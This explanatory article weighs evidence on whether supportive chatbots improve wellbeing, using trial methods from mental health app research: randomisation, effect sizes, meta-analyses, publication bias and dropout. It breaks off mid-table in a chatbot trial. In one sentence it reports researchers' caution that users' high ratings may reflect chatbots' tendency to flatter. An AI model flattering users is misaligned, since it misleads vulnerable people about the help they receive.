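# Do supportive chatbots improve wellbeing? Applying the trial standards of mental health apps

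## What does a randomised trial of a supportive chatbot measure?

A supportive chatbot is a program that people talk to for comfort, advice or help with low mood, worry or loneliness. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, but many people use general-purpose products such as ChatGPT instead. To test whether these conversations make people better off, researchers in medicine and psychology usually run a randomised trial. They assign volunteers by chance either to the product or to something else, and compare the two groups later. Researchers have run such trials on mental health apps for more than a decade. Trials of chatbots are newer, and many of the problems that can affect them have already occurred in the app trials.

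### Three kinds of product

An unguided app is a mental health app that a person uses without a therapist or coach. Its makers write the content in advance: lessons drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking therapy that teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts), breathing exercises, meditations and a mood diary. Everyone who opens a given lesson gets the same material. The makers usually offer the app as help with stress, anxiety or depression.

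A therapy chatbot delivers psychological help through conversation. Early examples such as Woebot and Wysa relied mainly on decision trees, which select each reply from a script based on what the user types or taps. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, generates its replies with a large language model trained on cognitive behavioural techniques. ChatGPT runs on the same kind of text-predicting software.

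General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have no set lessons. The user picks the subject, and may discuss a break-up between asking for a recipe and asking about tax. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) stress that these products were not designed or adequately validated for mental health support. Yet people mostly use these chatbots for it. Of the 276 members of the Belgian public in their survey, all of whom had used a chatbot for mental health support, 239 named ChatGPT and seven named Replika, a companion app.

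A general-purpose chatbot is hard to test because its content differs from user to user and its maker can change how it responds to distress from one month to the next. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its own standard, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's default model. A trial of one product is also limited evidence about another. A good result for Therabot may not apply to ChatGPT, which has different training and no treatment programme to complete.

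### How many people use chatbots this way

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how many young people in the United States seek emotional advice from chatbots. In November 2025 the team surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 through a panel that recruits households from random samples of postal addresses. Of these, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people. A year earlier the same team had found 13.1%, using slightly different wording.

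A newer survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, published in JAMA Network Open in November 2026, found a higher figure. According to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, in *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів*, 34.1% had ever turned to generative AI for help with psychological problems and 27% had in the previous month. Among those who had, 58.4% valued being able to use it at any hour, 49.6% felt less judged than by people, and 35.9% cited the lower cost. The outlet compares the 34.1% with 24.1% in 2025. McBain and colleagues report the same 24.1% for people aged 18 to 21, so part of the increase may come from the different age range.

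Estimates for adults are less settled. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that about 35% of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health concerns in a typical week. That weekly share is larger than the share McBain and colleagues found had ever tried it. But Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel and told respondents that "mental health concerns" included ordinary personal difficulties. They warn against treating their figures as national estimates. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites figures of about 37% for adults in the United Kingdom and 28% for a community sample in Australia. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* points out that such estimates vary widely with the sampling method and with what the researchers count as support.

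Records of conversations seem at first to contradict the surveys. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of a study of ChatGPT traffic, puts the volume in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes self-expression as a niche activity.

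Personal messages make up 1.9% of traffic, but that share is a poor guide to the number of people who send them. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is 47.5 million. The average user sent roughly 25 messages a week, so a hundred average users sent about 2,500, of which some 48 were personal. If a personal conversation takes five messages, those hundred users could have nine or ten such conversations in a week, or about forty in a month. A large minority of users could therefore each have one occasionally, and the share would still be 1.9%.

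People also report occasional use. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited 181 Belgian psychology students, 40% of whom had used a chatbot for mental health. More than two thirds of those 73 users did so rarely, and none did so daily. ChatGPT's user base keeps growing. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports more than 1 billion weekly users, so 1% of them is more than 10 million people.

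### Why a correlation cannot answer the question

In the 2026 survey of young adults, those who had recently used a chatbot for support had 2.29 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms, and 1.88 times the odds of anxiety symptoms, after adjustment for other characteristics. Odds are the number of people with a symptom divided by the number without it, and they make a gap look larger than percentages do. In the study of nearly 100,000 young adults described in the University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026), 52% of those who asked AI about their health screened positive for anxiety, compared with about 43% of the others. Their adjusted odds of screening positive were 52% higher. In a survey of 20,847 US adults that Malay Mail (2026) reported, people who used AI daily for any purpose also had 30% higher odds of at least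 moderate depression.

One explanation is that the chatbots make people worse. Yusen Zhai, who led the Florida study, describes a possible cycle in which a worried person asks for reassurance, gets an answer, thinks of a new doubt and asks again, becoming more worried. Another explanation is that people who already feel bad go looking for help. A third factor, such as isolation or losing a job, could also cause both the low mood and the chatbot use.

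Some evidence supports the help-seeking account. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health support from it, compared with almost half of those in severe distress. In the young-adult survey, chatbot users were also more likely than others to turn to friends and family, as one would expect of people who are struggling and looking for any available help. These findings do not rule out harm, since a chatbot could still make people who sought help because of distress feel worse.

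The correlation could appear even if chatbots reduced depression. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young adults are depressed, and that half of them (150 people) and a quarter of the rest (175 people) start using a chatbot. Suppose also that 20 of the 150 depressed users recover because of the chatbot, and that it harms nobody. Afterwards, 130 of the 325 users (40%) would be depressed, compared with 150 of the 675 non-users (22%). The odds ratio would be 2.33, almost exactly the same as in the 2026 survey.

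Asking users is not enough either. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of those who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that such ratings may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. Users also cannot know how the same month would have gone without the conversations.

### What randomisation fixes

In a trial, a computer randomly decides who gets the chatbot, so distress doesn't influence who ends up in which group. With enough participants, the two groups will have about the same share of people who are depressed, lonely, in therapy or newly unemployed, and of people with any trait the researchers didn't measure. In a survey, by contrast, researchers can adjust only for traits they recorded. If the groups differ at the end of a well-run trial, the cause is either what they received or chance.

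Randomisation also accounts for improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. People tend to sign up for help when they feel at their worst, and many bad spells ease by themselves. Both groups will show this improvement, so it cancels out when researchers compare them.

Most trials measure the result with short questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. Three questionnaires recur throughout this literature, and each covers the previous two weeks.

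| Questionnaire | What it asks | Total score | Better is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHQ-9 | How often nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood and poor sleep, have bothered the person (each 0 to 3) | 0 to 27 | Lower |
| GAD-7 | The same for seven symptoms of anxiety (each 0 to 3) | 0 to 21 | Lower |
| WHO-5 | How often five positive statements, such as feeling cheerful or calm, have been true (each 0 to 5) | 0 to 25 (some researchers multiply by four) | Higher |

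On the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a score of 10 is the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms.

Because the scales differ in length, researchers convert their results into an effect size, written d: the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, divided by the standard deviation, which expresses how widely individual scores spread around the average. (Hedges' g is the same quantity with a small correction for small samples.) Suppose both groups start a trial with an average PHQ-9 score of 14. After a month the chatbot group averages 9 and the comparison group 10, and the standard deviation is 5. Then

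d = (10 − 9) / 5 = 0.2.

The chatbot group improved by five points and the comparison group improved by four without the chatbot, so the chatbot's effect was one point. A company could still truthfully advertise that the chatbot group improved by five.

By convention, d = 0.2 is a small effect. When the standard deviation is 5, it corresponds to one point on the PHQ-9, which is the change from marking one symptom a step lower, for instance "several days" instead of "more than half the days". If the scores follow a bell curve and we draw one person at random from each group, the person from the chatbot group will have the better score about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effects of unguided apps have mostly been small as well. However, d also depends on how much participants' scores vary. If the researchers admit only people with similar scores, so that the standard deviation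 is 2.5, d rises to 0.4 even though the average benefit is still one point.

Detecting small effects also takes large trials. With 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of 5, the two averages will typically differ by about one point through chance alone, so a one-point result is compatible with a real benefit of three points or with slight harm. With 400 in each group, the margin of error shrinks to about plus or minus 0.7 points, and a one-point difference can be distinguished from zero.

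### Who counts in the comparison

Randomisation protects the comparison only if analysts keep the groups as chance formed them. Under the intention-to-treat rule, they count each participant in the group to which chance assigned them, whatever that person did afterwards. Someone assigned to the chatbot who never opened it therefore still counts in the chatbot group. Leaving such people out would bias the comparison again, because people who open the chatbot may already differ from those who don't.

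Suppose a chatbot has no effect. In each group of 100, 50 people improve by four points over the month and 50 stay the same, so both groups improve by two points on average. If the 50 people in the chatbot group who feel no better stop using it, an analyst who counts only the remaining users will compare their four-point improvement with the control group's two and wrongly report an effect of d = 0.4.

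Intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering the chatbot, which may be weaker than the effect of using it. If a chatbot lowers scores by two points in those who use it, but half of the group offered it never do, the trial will find a difference of one point. The effect of offering it is the relevant one for a health service deciding what to hand out, but someone who already talks to ChatGPT every evening may care more about the effect of using it, which is harder to measure. The analysis also relies on people who stopped using the product still answering the final questionnaire, and in app trials many do not.

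### What the researchers have to specify

"Do chatbots improve wellbeing?" is too vague for any trial to answer. A trial could test, for example, whether a month's access to a particular version of a particular chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores more than a month of keeping a journal, among adults who start with a score of 10 or more and are measured again eight weeks after the start.

The comparison group, the participants, the outcome measured and the timing can each change a trial's result. A chatbot that improves wellbeing more than a waiting list may not improve it more than keeping a journal. On a symptom scale where 0 is the best score, someone who starts at 4 can improve by at most four points, so a trial among contented students may find no effect where a trial among depressed adults would find one. A chatbot could ease anxiety but not depression, or lift someone's mood for an evening without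 changing a score that covers two weeks. Readers need all four details to interpret a headline that a chatbot made people feel better.

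## How large are the effects of unguided mental health apps?

At the end of a typical trial, people given access to a mental health app have slightly fewer symptoms than people given nothing. The difference is smaller when the comparison group is given something else to do. This evidence comes from meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes from all the trials researchers can find on a question, giving more weight to the more precise trials.

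### Early estimates, 2017 to 2022

In *The efficacy of smartphone-based mental health interventions for depressive symptoms*, Firth, Torous and colleagues (2017) pooled 18 trials with 3,414 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.38. The effect was 0.56 against inactive controls, most commonly a waitlist, whose members get nothing during the trial and can use the app afterwards. It was only 0.22 against active controls, whose members also had something to do, such as using a different app. On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5, these effects equal 2.8 and 1.1 points. Members of the same team found a similar gap for anxiety, with effects of 0.45 against inactive controls and 0.19 against active ones. Some of the gap probably comes from the expectations and attention that any app brings, whatever its content.

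*Standalone smartphone apps for mental health* (Weisel et al., 2019) reviewed 19 trials of apps used as the only psychological treatment by adults with raised symptoms. The trials had 3,681 participants and covered problems ranging from depression to smoking. The effect on depression was 0.33. The effect on anxiety was 0.30, but with only 479 participants it could have been due to chance. The apps had no detectable effect on drinking, self-injury or suicidal thoughts. Across all the trials that measured depression, the effect was 0.41 against waitlists and a non-significant 0.17 against other controls.

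The reviewers concluded that standalone apps "cannot be recommended" on the evidence then available, more because the evidence was thin than because it showed that apps fail. Only one of the 19 trials had a low risk of bias overall, and the reviewers feared that an ineffective app might keep people away from a treatment that works. They also compared their results with earlier reviews of web-based programmes, which reported far larger effects (about 0.90 for major depression), and suggested that professional support may explain part of the difference.

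Other researchers have reviewed the meta-analyses. Lecomte and colleagues graded the evidence for 37 results from seven meta-analyses in *Mobile Apps for Mental Health Issues* (2020) and rated it high-quality for eight. In 2022, Goldberg, Lam and colleagues examined 14 meta-analyses covering 145 trials of phone-based programmes. To call an effect convincing, they required more than 1,000 participants, a p-value below one in a million, limited disagreement between trials and no sign of publication bias. None of the 34 effects they examined met all four conditions. Eight met the first two, including some advantages of apps over inactive controls. Effects tended to be smaller when the comparison was more demanding.

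### The 176-trial meta-analysis

More than 100 new trials appeared after 2019. *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024) pooled 176 trials and found effects of 0.28 on depression and 0.26 on generalised anxiety. The depression estimate is precise because it draws on 33,567 participants. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.23 to 0.33, according to The Mental Elf's summary of the paper, *Apps for depression and anxiety*. About 14% of the apps came with human guidance, so the figure is a close but inexact estimate for unguided apps. *The efficacy of mindfulness apps on symptoms of depression and anxiety* (Linardon, 2023), an earlier analysis of 43 trials of mindfulness apps alone, found similar effects of 0.24 on depression and 0.28 on anxiety.

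Of the trials behind the 0.28 estimate, 60% compared the app with an inactive control, 23% with a placebo app (one that resembles the tested app but lacks its supposed active ingredient) and 11% with usual care, according to Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*. Effects on depression were again larger against inactive controls than against placebo apps or usual care. The two summaries disagree about anxiety. The Mental Elf reports the same pattern, while Simply Psychology reports it only for trials in which anxiety was the main target.

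A few trials compared apps with established treatments. For depression, the average difference was −0.08, slightly in favour of the established treatment and not statistically significant. But the average comes from only eight comparisons, five of them with face-to-face treatment, which is too few to conclude that an app can replace a therapist.

About 43% of the trials set no minimum level of symptoms for participants, which probably lowers the average effect. The effect size was 0.38 for apps that mainly targeted depression.

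The average effects barely changed when Linardon and colleagues removed small trials and those with a higher risk of bias. This is only partly reassuring, because just 6% of the 176 trials met all five of the team's quality criteria, and 39% met two or fewer. *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, which rates the same trials on 20 indicators, also reports that methodological concerns were common. In most of the trials, participants knew whether they had the app when they rated their own symptoms, and removing the worst trials cannot correct a flaw that most of the others share. Nearly all the trials also measured the outcome within 12 weeks, and more than half within four, so they provide little evidence on whether the benefit lasts.

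### Updates from 2025 and 2026

Kulke, Fuhrmann and colleagues updated the 2019 review of standalone apps in 2025. They found 72 trials with 21,702 participants and significant benefits for depression, anxiety and sleep, according to *Standalone mental health apps improve symptoms*, a summary on HealthManagement.org. The effects on depression and anxiety were small but still positive after a correction for publication bias. According to the summary, the evidence supports cautious use for all three problems, which is a more favourable conclusion than the 2019 review reached.

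Effects may be larger among people who are already depressed. *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression* (2025) pools 17 studies, totalling 2,821 people with mild to severe depression, and gives an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. Results varied greatly between studies.

*Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) coded 34 techniques, such as relaxation and activity scheduling, in 169 trials to find out which ones produce the benefit. Groups given more techniques improved more, and almost every technique appeared to help with depression, mostly by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. However, the app groups averaged nearly seven techniques and the control groups fewer than one. Each technique's apparent effect therefore partly reflects having an app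 at all, which makes it hard to tell which techniques are useful.

In *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, Bell, Linardon and colleagues (2026) gathered 110 trials of self-guided apps for conditions including depression, insomnia and eating disorders. Of the 81 distinct apps, 42 were publicly available. These had an average effect of 0.33, but only 0.01 when compared with active controls. The apps that were not publicly available had an average effect of 0.45.

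| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Against inactive controls | Against active or other controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firth and colleagues | Depression | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Weisel and colleagues | Depression | 0.41 (waitlists only) | 0.17 |
| Bell and colleagues, available apps | Each app's target symptoms | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Bell and colleagues, other apps | Each app's target symptoms | 0.51 | 0.38 |

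The rows are only roughly comparable because researchers define active and inactive controls differently. For example, Bell and colleagues count usual care as active. The 0.01 estimate is also fragile because it rests on 15 comparisons, and three strongly negative ones pull it down: two from a trial of an app for substance use and one from a trial of a sleep app with 4,052 participants. The other comparisons that the team lists have a simple average of about 0.2, close to the early estimates. The confidence interval, −0.21 to 0.24, includes both 0.2 and zero.

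Effects also vary widely around the average. For available apps, Bell and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval of −0.60 to 1.27, the range in which the true effect in a new trial of this kind would probably fall. If true effects follow a bell curve, the app would do worse than the comparison in about a quarter of such trials. Some of the variation comes from combining different conditions and control groups. Even so, nobody can infer the effect of a particular app from the average, let alone the effect of a chatbot.

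### How small trials and missing trials inflate the average

Publication bias arises when trials with striking results are more likely to be published. It distorts the evidence most when trials are small. Suppose an app has a true effect of 0.2, and 100 teams each test it with 25 people per group. With groups this small, chance typically moves the result by about 0.28 in either direction. A result must be about 0.55 or more to be statistically significant, so a team that measures the true effect exactly will report no significant effect. About ten teams will get a significant result by luck, and the average effect they measure will be 0.69, more than three times the true effect.

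If journals publish every trial with a significant result but only one in five of the others, a meta-analyst who averages the published trials will get an effect of about 0.35 instead of 0.2, even if every team was honest. With 400 people per group, about 80 of the 100 teams would get a significant result, and their average effect would be 0.22, so leaving the other trials unpublished would matter much less.

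Meta-analysts look for this bias by plotting each trial's effect against its precision. Without bias, the small trials should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If small trials with poor results seem to be missing, the trim-and-fill method adds hypothetical ones to restore the symmetry and recalculates the average. When Bell and colleagues used this method, the estimated effect of publicly available apps fell from 0.33 to 0.17.

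The corrected figure is a reason to doubt the original one, but it is not a better estimate. The same procedure raised the effect for the other apps from 0.45 to 0.65, which would imply that researchers had been hiding their best results, and that seems unlikely. Small trials can also differ from large ones for reasons other than publication bias. A team with 40 participants may recruit people with worse symptoms, for example, or telephone them more often. Firth and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias in 2017, but tests for it often fail to detect it when there are only 18 trials.

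### Is a small effect worth having?

If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, the effect of 0.28 that Linardon and colleagues found equals 1.4 points. Clinicians commonly treat a drop of five points as a change that matters to a patient. That threshold applies to the change in one person, while 1.4 points is the difference between two averages, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Suppose the comparison group improves by four points on average, the app group by 5.4, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 5. Then about 42% of the comparison group and 53% of the app group improve by at least five points, which is one more person for every nine offered the app.

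That last figure is the number needed to treat, which is how many people must get the app for one more to benefit than would have without it. Linardon and colleagues put it at 11.5 for depression and 12.4 for anxiety. It depends on how researchers convert an average effect into a count of people. The 11.5 corresponds to a comparison group in which 20% of people respond. An effect of 0.28 raises that share to 28.7%, an increase of 0.087, and 1 divided by 0.087 is 11.5. Weisel and colleagues reported 5.43 for an effect of 0.33. Their number is lower mostly because they used a different formula, based on how often a random app user ends up with a better score than a random member of the comparison group. That formula would turn 0.28 into 6.4. The numbers for two products are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

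An average gain of 1.4 points could also mean that 28% of users gain five points and the rest gain nothing. If those users were a random subset, scores would be more spread out in the app group than in the comparison group. Linardon and colleagues found them less spread out. This fits a modest benefit for many users better than a large benefit for a random minority, but it also fits larger gains among the people with the worst symptoms.

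Simply Psychology calls small effects "likely meaningful at the public health level" because apps can reach so many people. If a million people used an app and one in 11.5 benefited, it would help about 87,000 people at a small fraction of the cost of a million courses of therapy. For someone facing a six-month wait for a therapist, a probable gain of a point or so may be worth a few minutes a day.

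This multiplication relies on some generous assumptions. Trial participants volunteered, and researchers reminded them to take part, whereas many people who download an app soon forget it. If the true effect is the 0.17 that Bell and colleagues obtained after correcting for missing trials, the number needed to treat rises to about 20, and the estimate of 87,000 people falls to about 50,000. The comparison group matters even more. A health service has no reason to buy an app that is no better than a diary or a free booklet, even if the app is better than nothing and reaches many people. The evidence therefore supports offering a cheap, well-tested app to someone who would otherwise get nothing. It supports paying for one much less strongly where other simple help is available, and it does not support presenting an app as a substitute for treatment of serious depression.

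### How many people a trial needs

A benefit of one PHQ-9 point may be worth having, but most trials are too small to detect it. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A simple rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 / d².

The rule follows from how much the difference between the groups' averages varies by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error of that difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect, d, must be about 2.8 times this standard error. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7/d², which researchers round to 16/d².

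| True effect (d) | PHQ-9 points, if the standard deviation is 5 | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 64 |
| 0.28 | 1.4 | about 200 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. The trials that Kraiss and colleagues collected had 247 participants on average, or about 124 per group if split equally between two groups. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is 0.36, but only about a one in three chance if it is 0.2.

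A team that tests a chatbot against a waitlist may hope for an effect of 0.5 and recruit 64 people per group. For a comparison with journaling or another active control, the app trials suggest planning for an effect of 0.2 at most, which requires at least 400 per group. The difference between a chatbot and a good app could easily be only 0.1, which requires 1,600 per group. Testing whether a chatbot helps lonely people more than others also requires 1,600 per group, if lonely people make up half the sample and the two effects differ by 0.2.

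Small chatbot trials can miss a real effect or exaggerate one. If a trial with 50 people per group shows no difference between a chatbot and a journal, the chatbot may still be as helpful as the average app, or mildly harmful. If a trial with 25 people per group shows a significant effect size of 0.7, the true effect is probably much smaller.

The rule counts only people who answer the final questionnaire. If a quarter of participants do not answer it, a team that needs 400 people per group has to recruit more than 530 per group.

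## What does dropout do to the results?

Dropout shrinks the sample, which researchers can offset by recruiting extra people. It also biases the results if the people who stop answering have fared better or worse than those who continue, and recruiting more people does not correct that. App trials are especially prone to this bias because participants can easily delete the app or ignore an emailed questionnaire.

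### Dropout and non-use

*The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) describes two ways people leave a trial of an online health programme. Some stop answering the researchers' questionnaires (dropout). Others stop using the product (non-use) but may go on answering questionnaires for months. The "law" is the observation that a substantial share of participants in any such trial will do one or the other. Loss of interest probably causes both, so dropout tends to follow non-use, but either can happen alone.

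When participants don't use the product, a trial finds a smaller effect, but the result still measures the effect of offering it. Dropout is harder to deal with because an intention-to-treat analysis needs a score from everyone. Analysts have to estimate any missing scores or leave those people out.

People give up far less often in a trial than outside one. Eysenbach compares users of MoodGYM, a web-based depression programme with five modules. In a trial, 41 of 182 people (22.5%) completed all five, compared with 97 of 19,607 casual visitors to the website (0.5%). In each setting, a roughly constant share gave up at each module, so these totals imply that about 74% of trial participants and 35% of visitors got through each one. Eysenbach attributes the gap partly to research assistants who contacted the trial participants.

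### How many people leave

Torous and colleagues pooled 18 trials of depression apps, with 3,336 participants, in *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2020). They found a dropout rate of 26.2%, which rose to 47.8% after a trim-and-fill correction for unpublished trials. The corrected figure is only a rough guide, but larger trials did have higher dropout rates. Eysenbach also reports that journal editors view substantial dropout unfavorably, which would keep some trials with high dropout from being published.

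*Attrition and adherence in smartphone-delivered interventions for mental health problems* (Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz, 2020) reviewed 70 trials and found average dropout of 24.1% at short-term follow-up and 35.5% later. Trials that paid participants or reminded them to use the app lost fewer people. Trials that enrolled people online lost more than those that enrolled them by telephone or in person. Torous and colleagues had found no difference in dropout between paid and unpaid assessments, but they compared far fewer trials.

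*Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Clinical Trials of Depression and Anxiety Apps* (Liu, Torous and colleagues, 2025), a newer review of 79 trials among people with depression or anxiety, found somewhat lower dropout. In these trials, 18% of participants missed the questionnaire at the end of the programme and 28% missed a later follow-up. About 92% opened the app at least once, and 62% used it as much as the trial required. According to HCPLive (2025), the researchers consider this dropout comparable to that in trials of face-to-face therapy (about 17%) and of drugs (15 to 30%).

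Some trials did much worse than these averages. *Digitally managing depression*, a fully remote trial of the app juli, lost 49.8% of its participants by week eight, most of them within two weeks. In another remote trial, *The Use and Effectiveness of Mobile Apps for Depression*, 57.9% of the 420 people assigned one of two interactive apps never downloaded it.

Most people who download an app on their own give up much sooner. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) used records from a panel of phone users to study 93 popular Android apps. Of the people who installed and tried the median app, only 3.3% opened it on day 30. This measure is strict because it usually misses people who use the app once a week. *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?* reports 21-day retention of 37% in 2019 and 31% in 2020, apparently using a looser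 definition. By contrast, in *Adherence and Engagement With a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Conversational Agent*, a study of 49 people with chronic pain, 70% were still using the therapy chatbot Wysa after 30 days.

Baumel and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Research staff contact participants, assess them repeatedly and often pay them, and trials tend to attract people who are likely to keep using the product.

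### How dropout can create a false effect

Suppose again that the product, this time an app, does nothing: in each group of 100, 50 people improve by four points and 50 not at all, an average of 2.0. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 people in the app group who feel no better ignore the final questionnaire, while everyone in the comparison group answers it. The analyst has scores from 60 app users, 50 of whom improved, and calculates an average improvement of

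(50 × 4 + 10 × 0) / 60 = 3.3 points.

The comparison group's average is still 2.0, so the app's benefit appears to be 1.3 points. If the standard deviation is 5, that is d = 0.27, almost exactly the average effect on depression in the 176-trial meta-analysis.

Some trials do lose people this unevenly. In a week-long experiment in *A Gamified Mobile App That Helps People Develop the Metacognitive Skills*, 41 of 100 people assigned to the app dropped out, compared with 17 of 100 controls. The researchers attributed this partly to the extra time and effort the app required. The usual gap is much smaller. In the 169 trials that Kraiss and colleagues collected, dropout averaged 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups. At those rates, the false benefit in the example would be less than 0.2 points if nobody who dropped out of either group had improved.

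Equal dropout can still bias the results. Suppose 25 people leave the app group because they feel no better, and 25 leave the waitlist because they have recovered and no longer want the app. The remaining app users improve by an average of 2.7 points and the remaining waitlist members by 1.3, which again creates a false benefit of 1.3 points.

People drop out for opposite reasons. In *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study*, psychiatric outpatients who had left a study of an app often said their health complaints were too severe. In *App-based mindfulness meditation reduces stress in novice meditators*, a trial of the meditation app Headspace, the researchers suggest that some people may have stopped meditating because they were content with their progress. An analyst who knows only how many people left therefore cannot tell in which direction dropout biased the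 results.

Analysts can add to the problem by excluding people whose scores they have. Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz looked at trials that reported results both for everyone assigned to a group and for only those who followed the programme. The two effect sizes differed by 0.18 on average. That is nearly as large as the whole effect of an app against an active control, which is about 0.2, though the reviewers regard the difference as modest.

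### What the statistical remedies assume

The simplest approach is to analyse only the people who answered. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials*, a review of workplace mental health programmes, warns that this biases the results when dropout rates differ between groups. Analysts have two better methods.

The first is multiple imputation. A computer predicts each missing score from what the researchers know about the person, such as the starting score and any earlier answers, using the people who did answer as a guide. It adds random variation to each prediction, since a prediction is less certain than a real answer, and repeats the process to produce several completed data sets. The analyst estimates the effect in each one and averages the estimates. The uncertainty of that average is

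total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B,

where m is the number of data sets, W is the average variance of the estimate within a data set, and B is the variance of the estimates between data sets. If the known facts predict the missing scores poorly, the data sets disagree, B grows and the confidence interval widens.

The second method, a mixed model, uses every answer people gave without filling in the missing ones. It describes how scores change over time in each group and allows each person to start from a different level. Someone who answered for three weeks and then left still contributes three weeks of data.

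Both methods normally assume that scores are "missing at random". This means that among people with the same recorded history, those who leave would have scored the same on average as those who stay. Despite the name, leaving can depend on that history. If people who feel bad in week three often skip week four, the analyst can allow for that because the week-three score is on record. Scores are "missing not at random" when the unseen score itself affects whether the person answers. For example, if someone's mood collapses after the week-three survey and they stop answering because of it, the data contain no record of the collapse.

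In the first example, whether imputation helps depends on whether the researchers ran a survey halfway through. If the 40 disappointed users had reported no improvement in week two, imputation would predict little improvement for them in week four and bring the app group's average back towards 2.0. If the researchers had only starting scores, and these were unrelated to later improvement, imputation would predict about 3.3 points of improvement for each missing person, and the false effect would remain. In practice, starting characteristics often help little. Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz found none that reliably predicted who would leave.

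Nobody can check the assumption against the recorded data, because the check would need the missing scores. Analysts can instead work out how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion, which is called a sensitivity analysis. They make the predicted outcomes of everyone missing from the app group worse by a fixed amount, δ, and recalculate. If a share p of the group is missing, the estimated benefit shrinks by p × δ. For a benefit of 1.4 PHQ-9 points and 28% dropout, the benefit disappears when

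0.28 × δ = 1.4, so δ = 5.

To cancel the average benefit, the missing people would need to have done five points worse, on average, than similar people who stayed, which is a large difference. At the corrected dropout rate of 47.8%, a difference of 2.9 points would be enough. A smaller difference would remove statistical significance. With 400 people per group and a margin of error of about 0.7 points, a difference of 2.5 points would remove it even at 28% dropout.

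Another option is to assume that nobody who dropped out improved. In the first example this gives the correct answer, 2.0 points of improvement in both groups. But it can still overstate the app's benefit, even though it looks cautious. In the second example, people left the waitlist because they had recovered, so the estimated improvement would be only 1.0 point for the waitlist and 2.0 for the app group, and a false benefit of one point would remain.

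### Do chatbots have the same problem?

Trials of early therapy chatbots also lost many participants, although a conversation might hold people's interest better than a series of lessons. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, pooled 41 trials, mostly of scripted programs, and found that 21.8% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out. Their odds of dropping out were 1.28 times those of the comparison groups, which corresponds to dropout rates of roughly 22% and 18%.

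In trials of up to eight weeks, this imbalance appeared when the comparison group was a waitlist (odds ratio 1.52) but not when it was an active control (0.96). One likely reason is that people on a waitlist stay in the trial because they will get the product at the end.

Generative chatbots might do better, since they can respond to whatever a person writes. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, using Limbic Care, an app that uses large language models. Limbic, which makes the app, ran the trial. The team recruited 540 adults in the United States who had raised symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy, and randomly assigned 322 to the app and 218 to a digital workbook for six weeks.

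Both products taught the same cognitive behavioural material, and participants chose a course on low mood, worry or sleep. The workbook presented the material as fixed text and images with blank boxes to fill in. The app turned the exercises into conversations. It also offered open-ended chat and "guided sessions", in which the chatbot discussed a problem with the participant and then recommended an exercise. The team encouraged both groups to use their product four times a week.

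Use and symptoms were both primary outcomes, meaning the researchers had planned to judge the trial by them. They excluded nine members of the workbook group from the analysis because those members had access to both products.

| Result | App | Workbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times opened over six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
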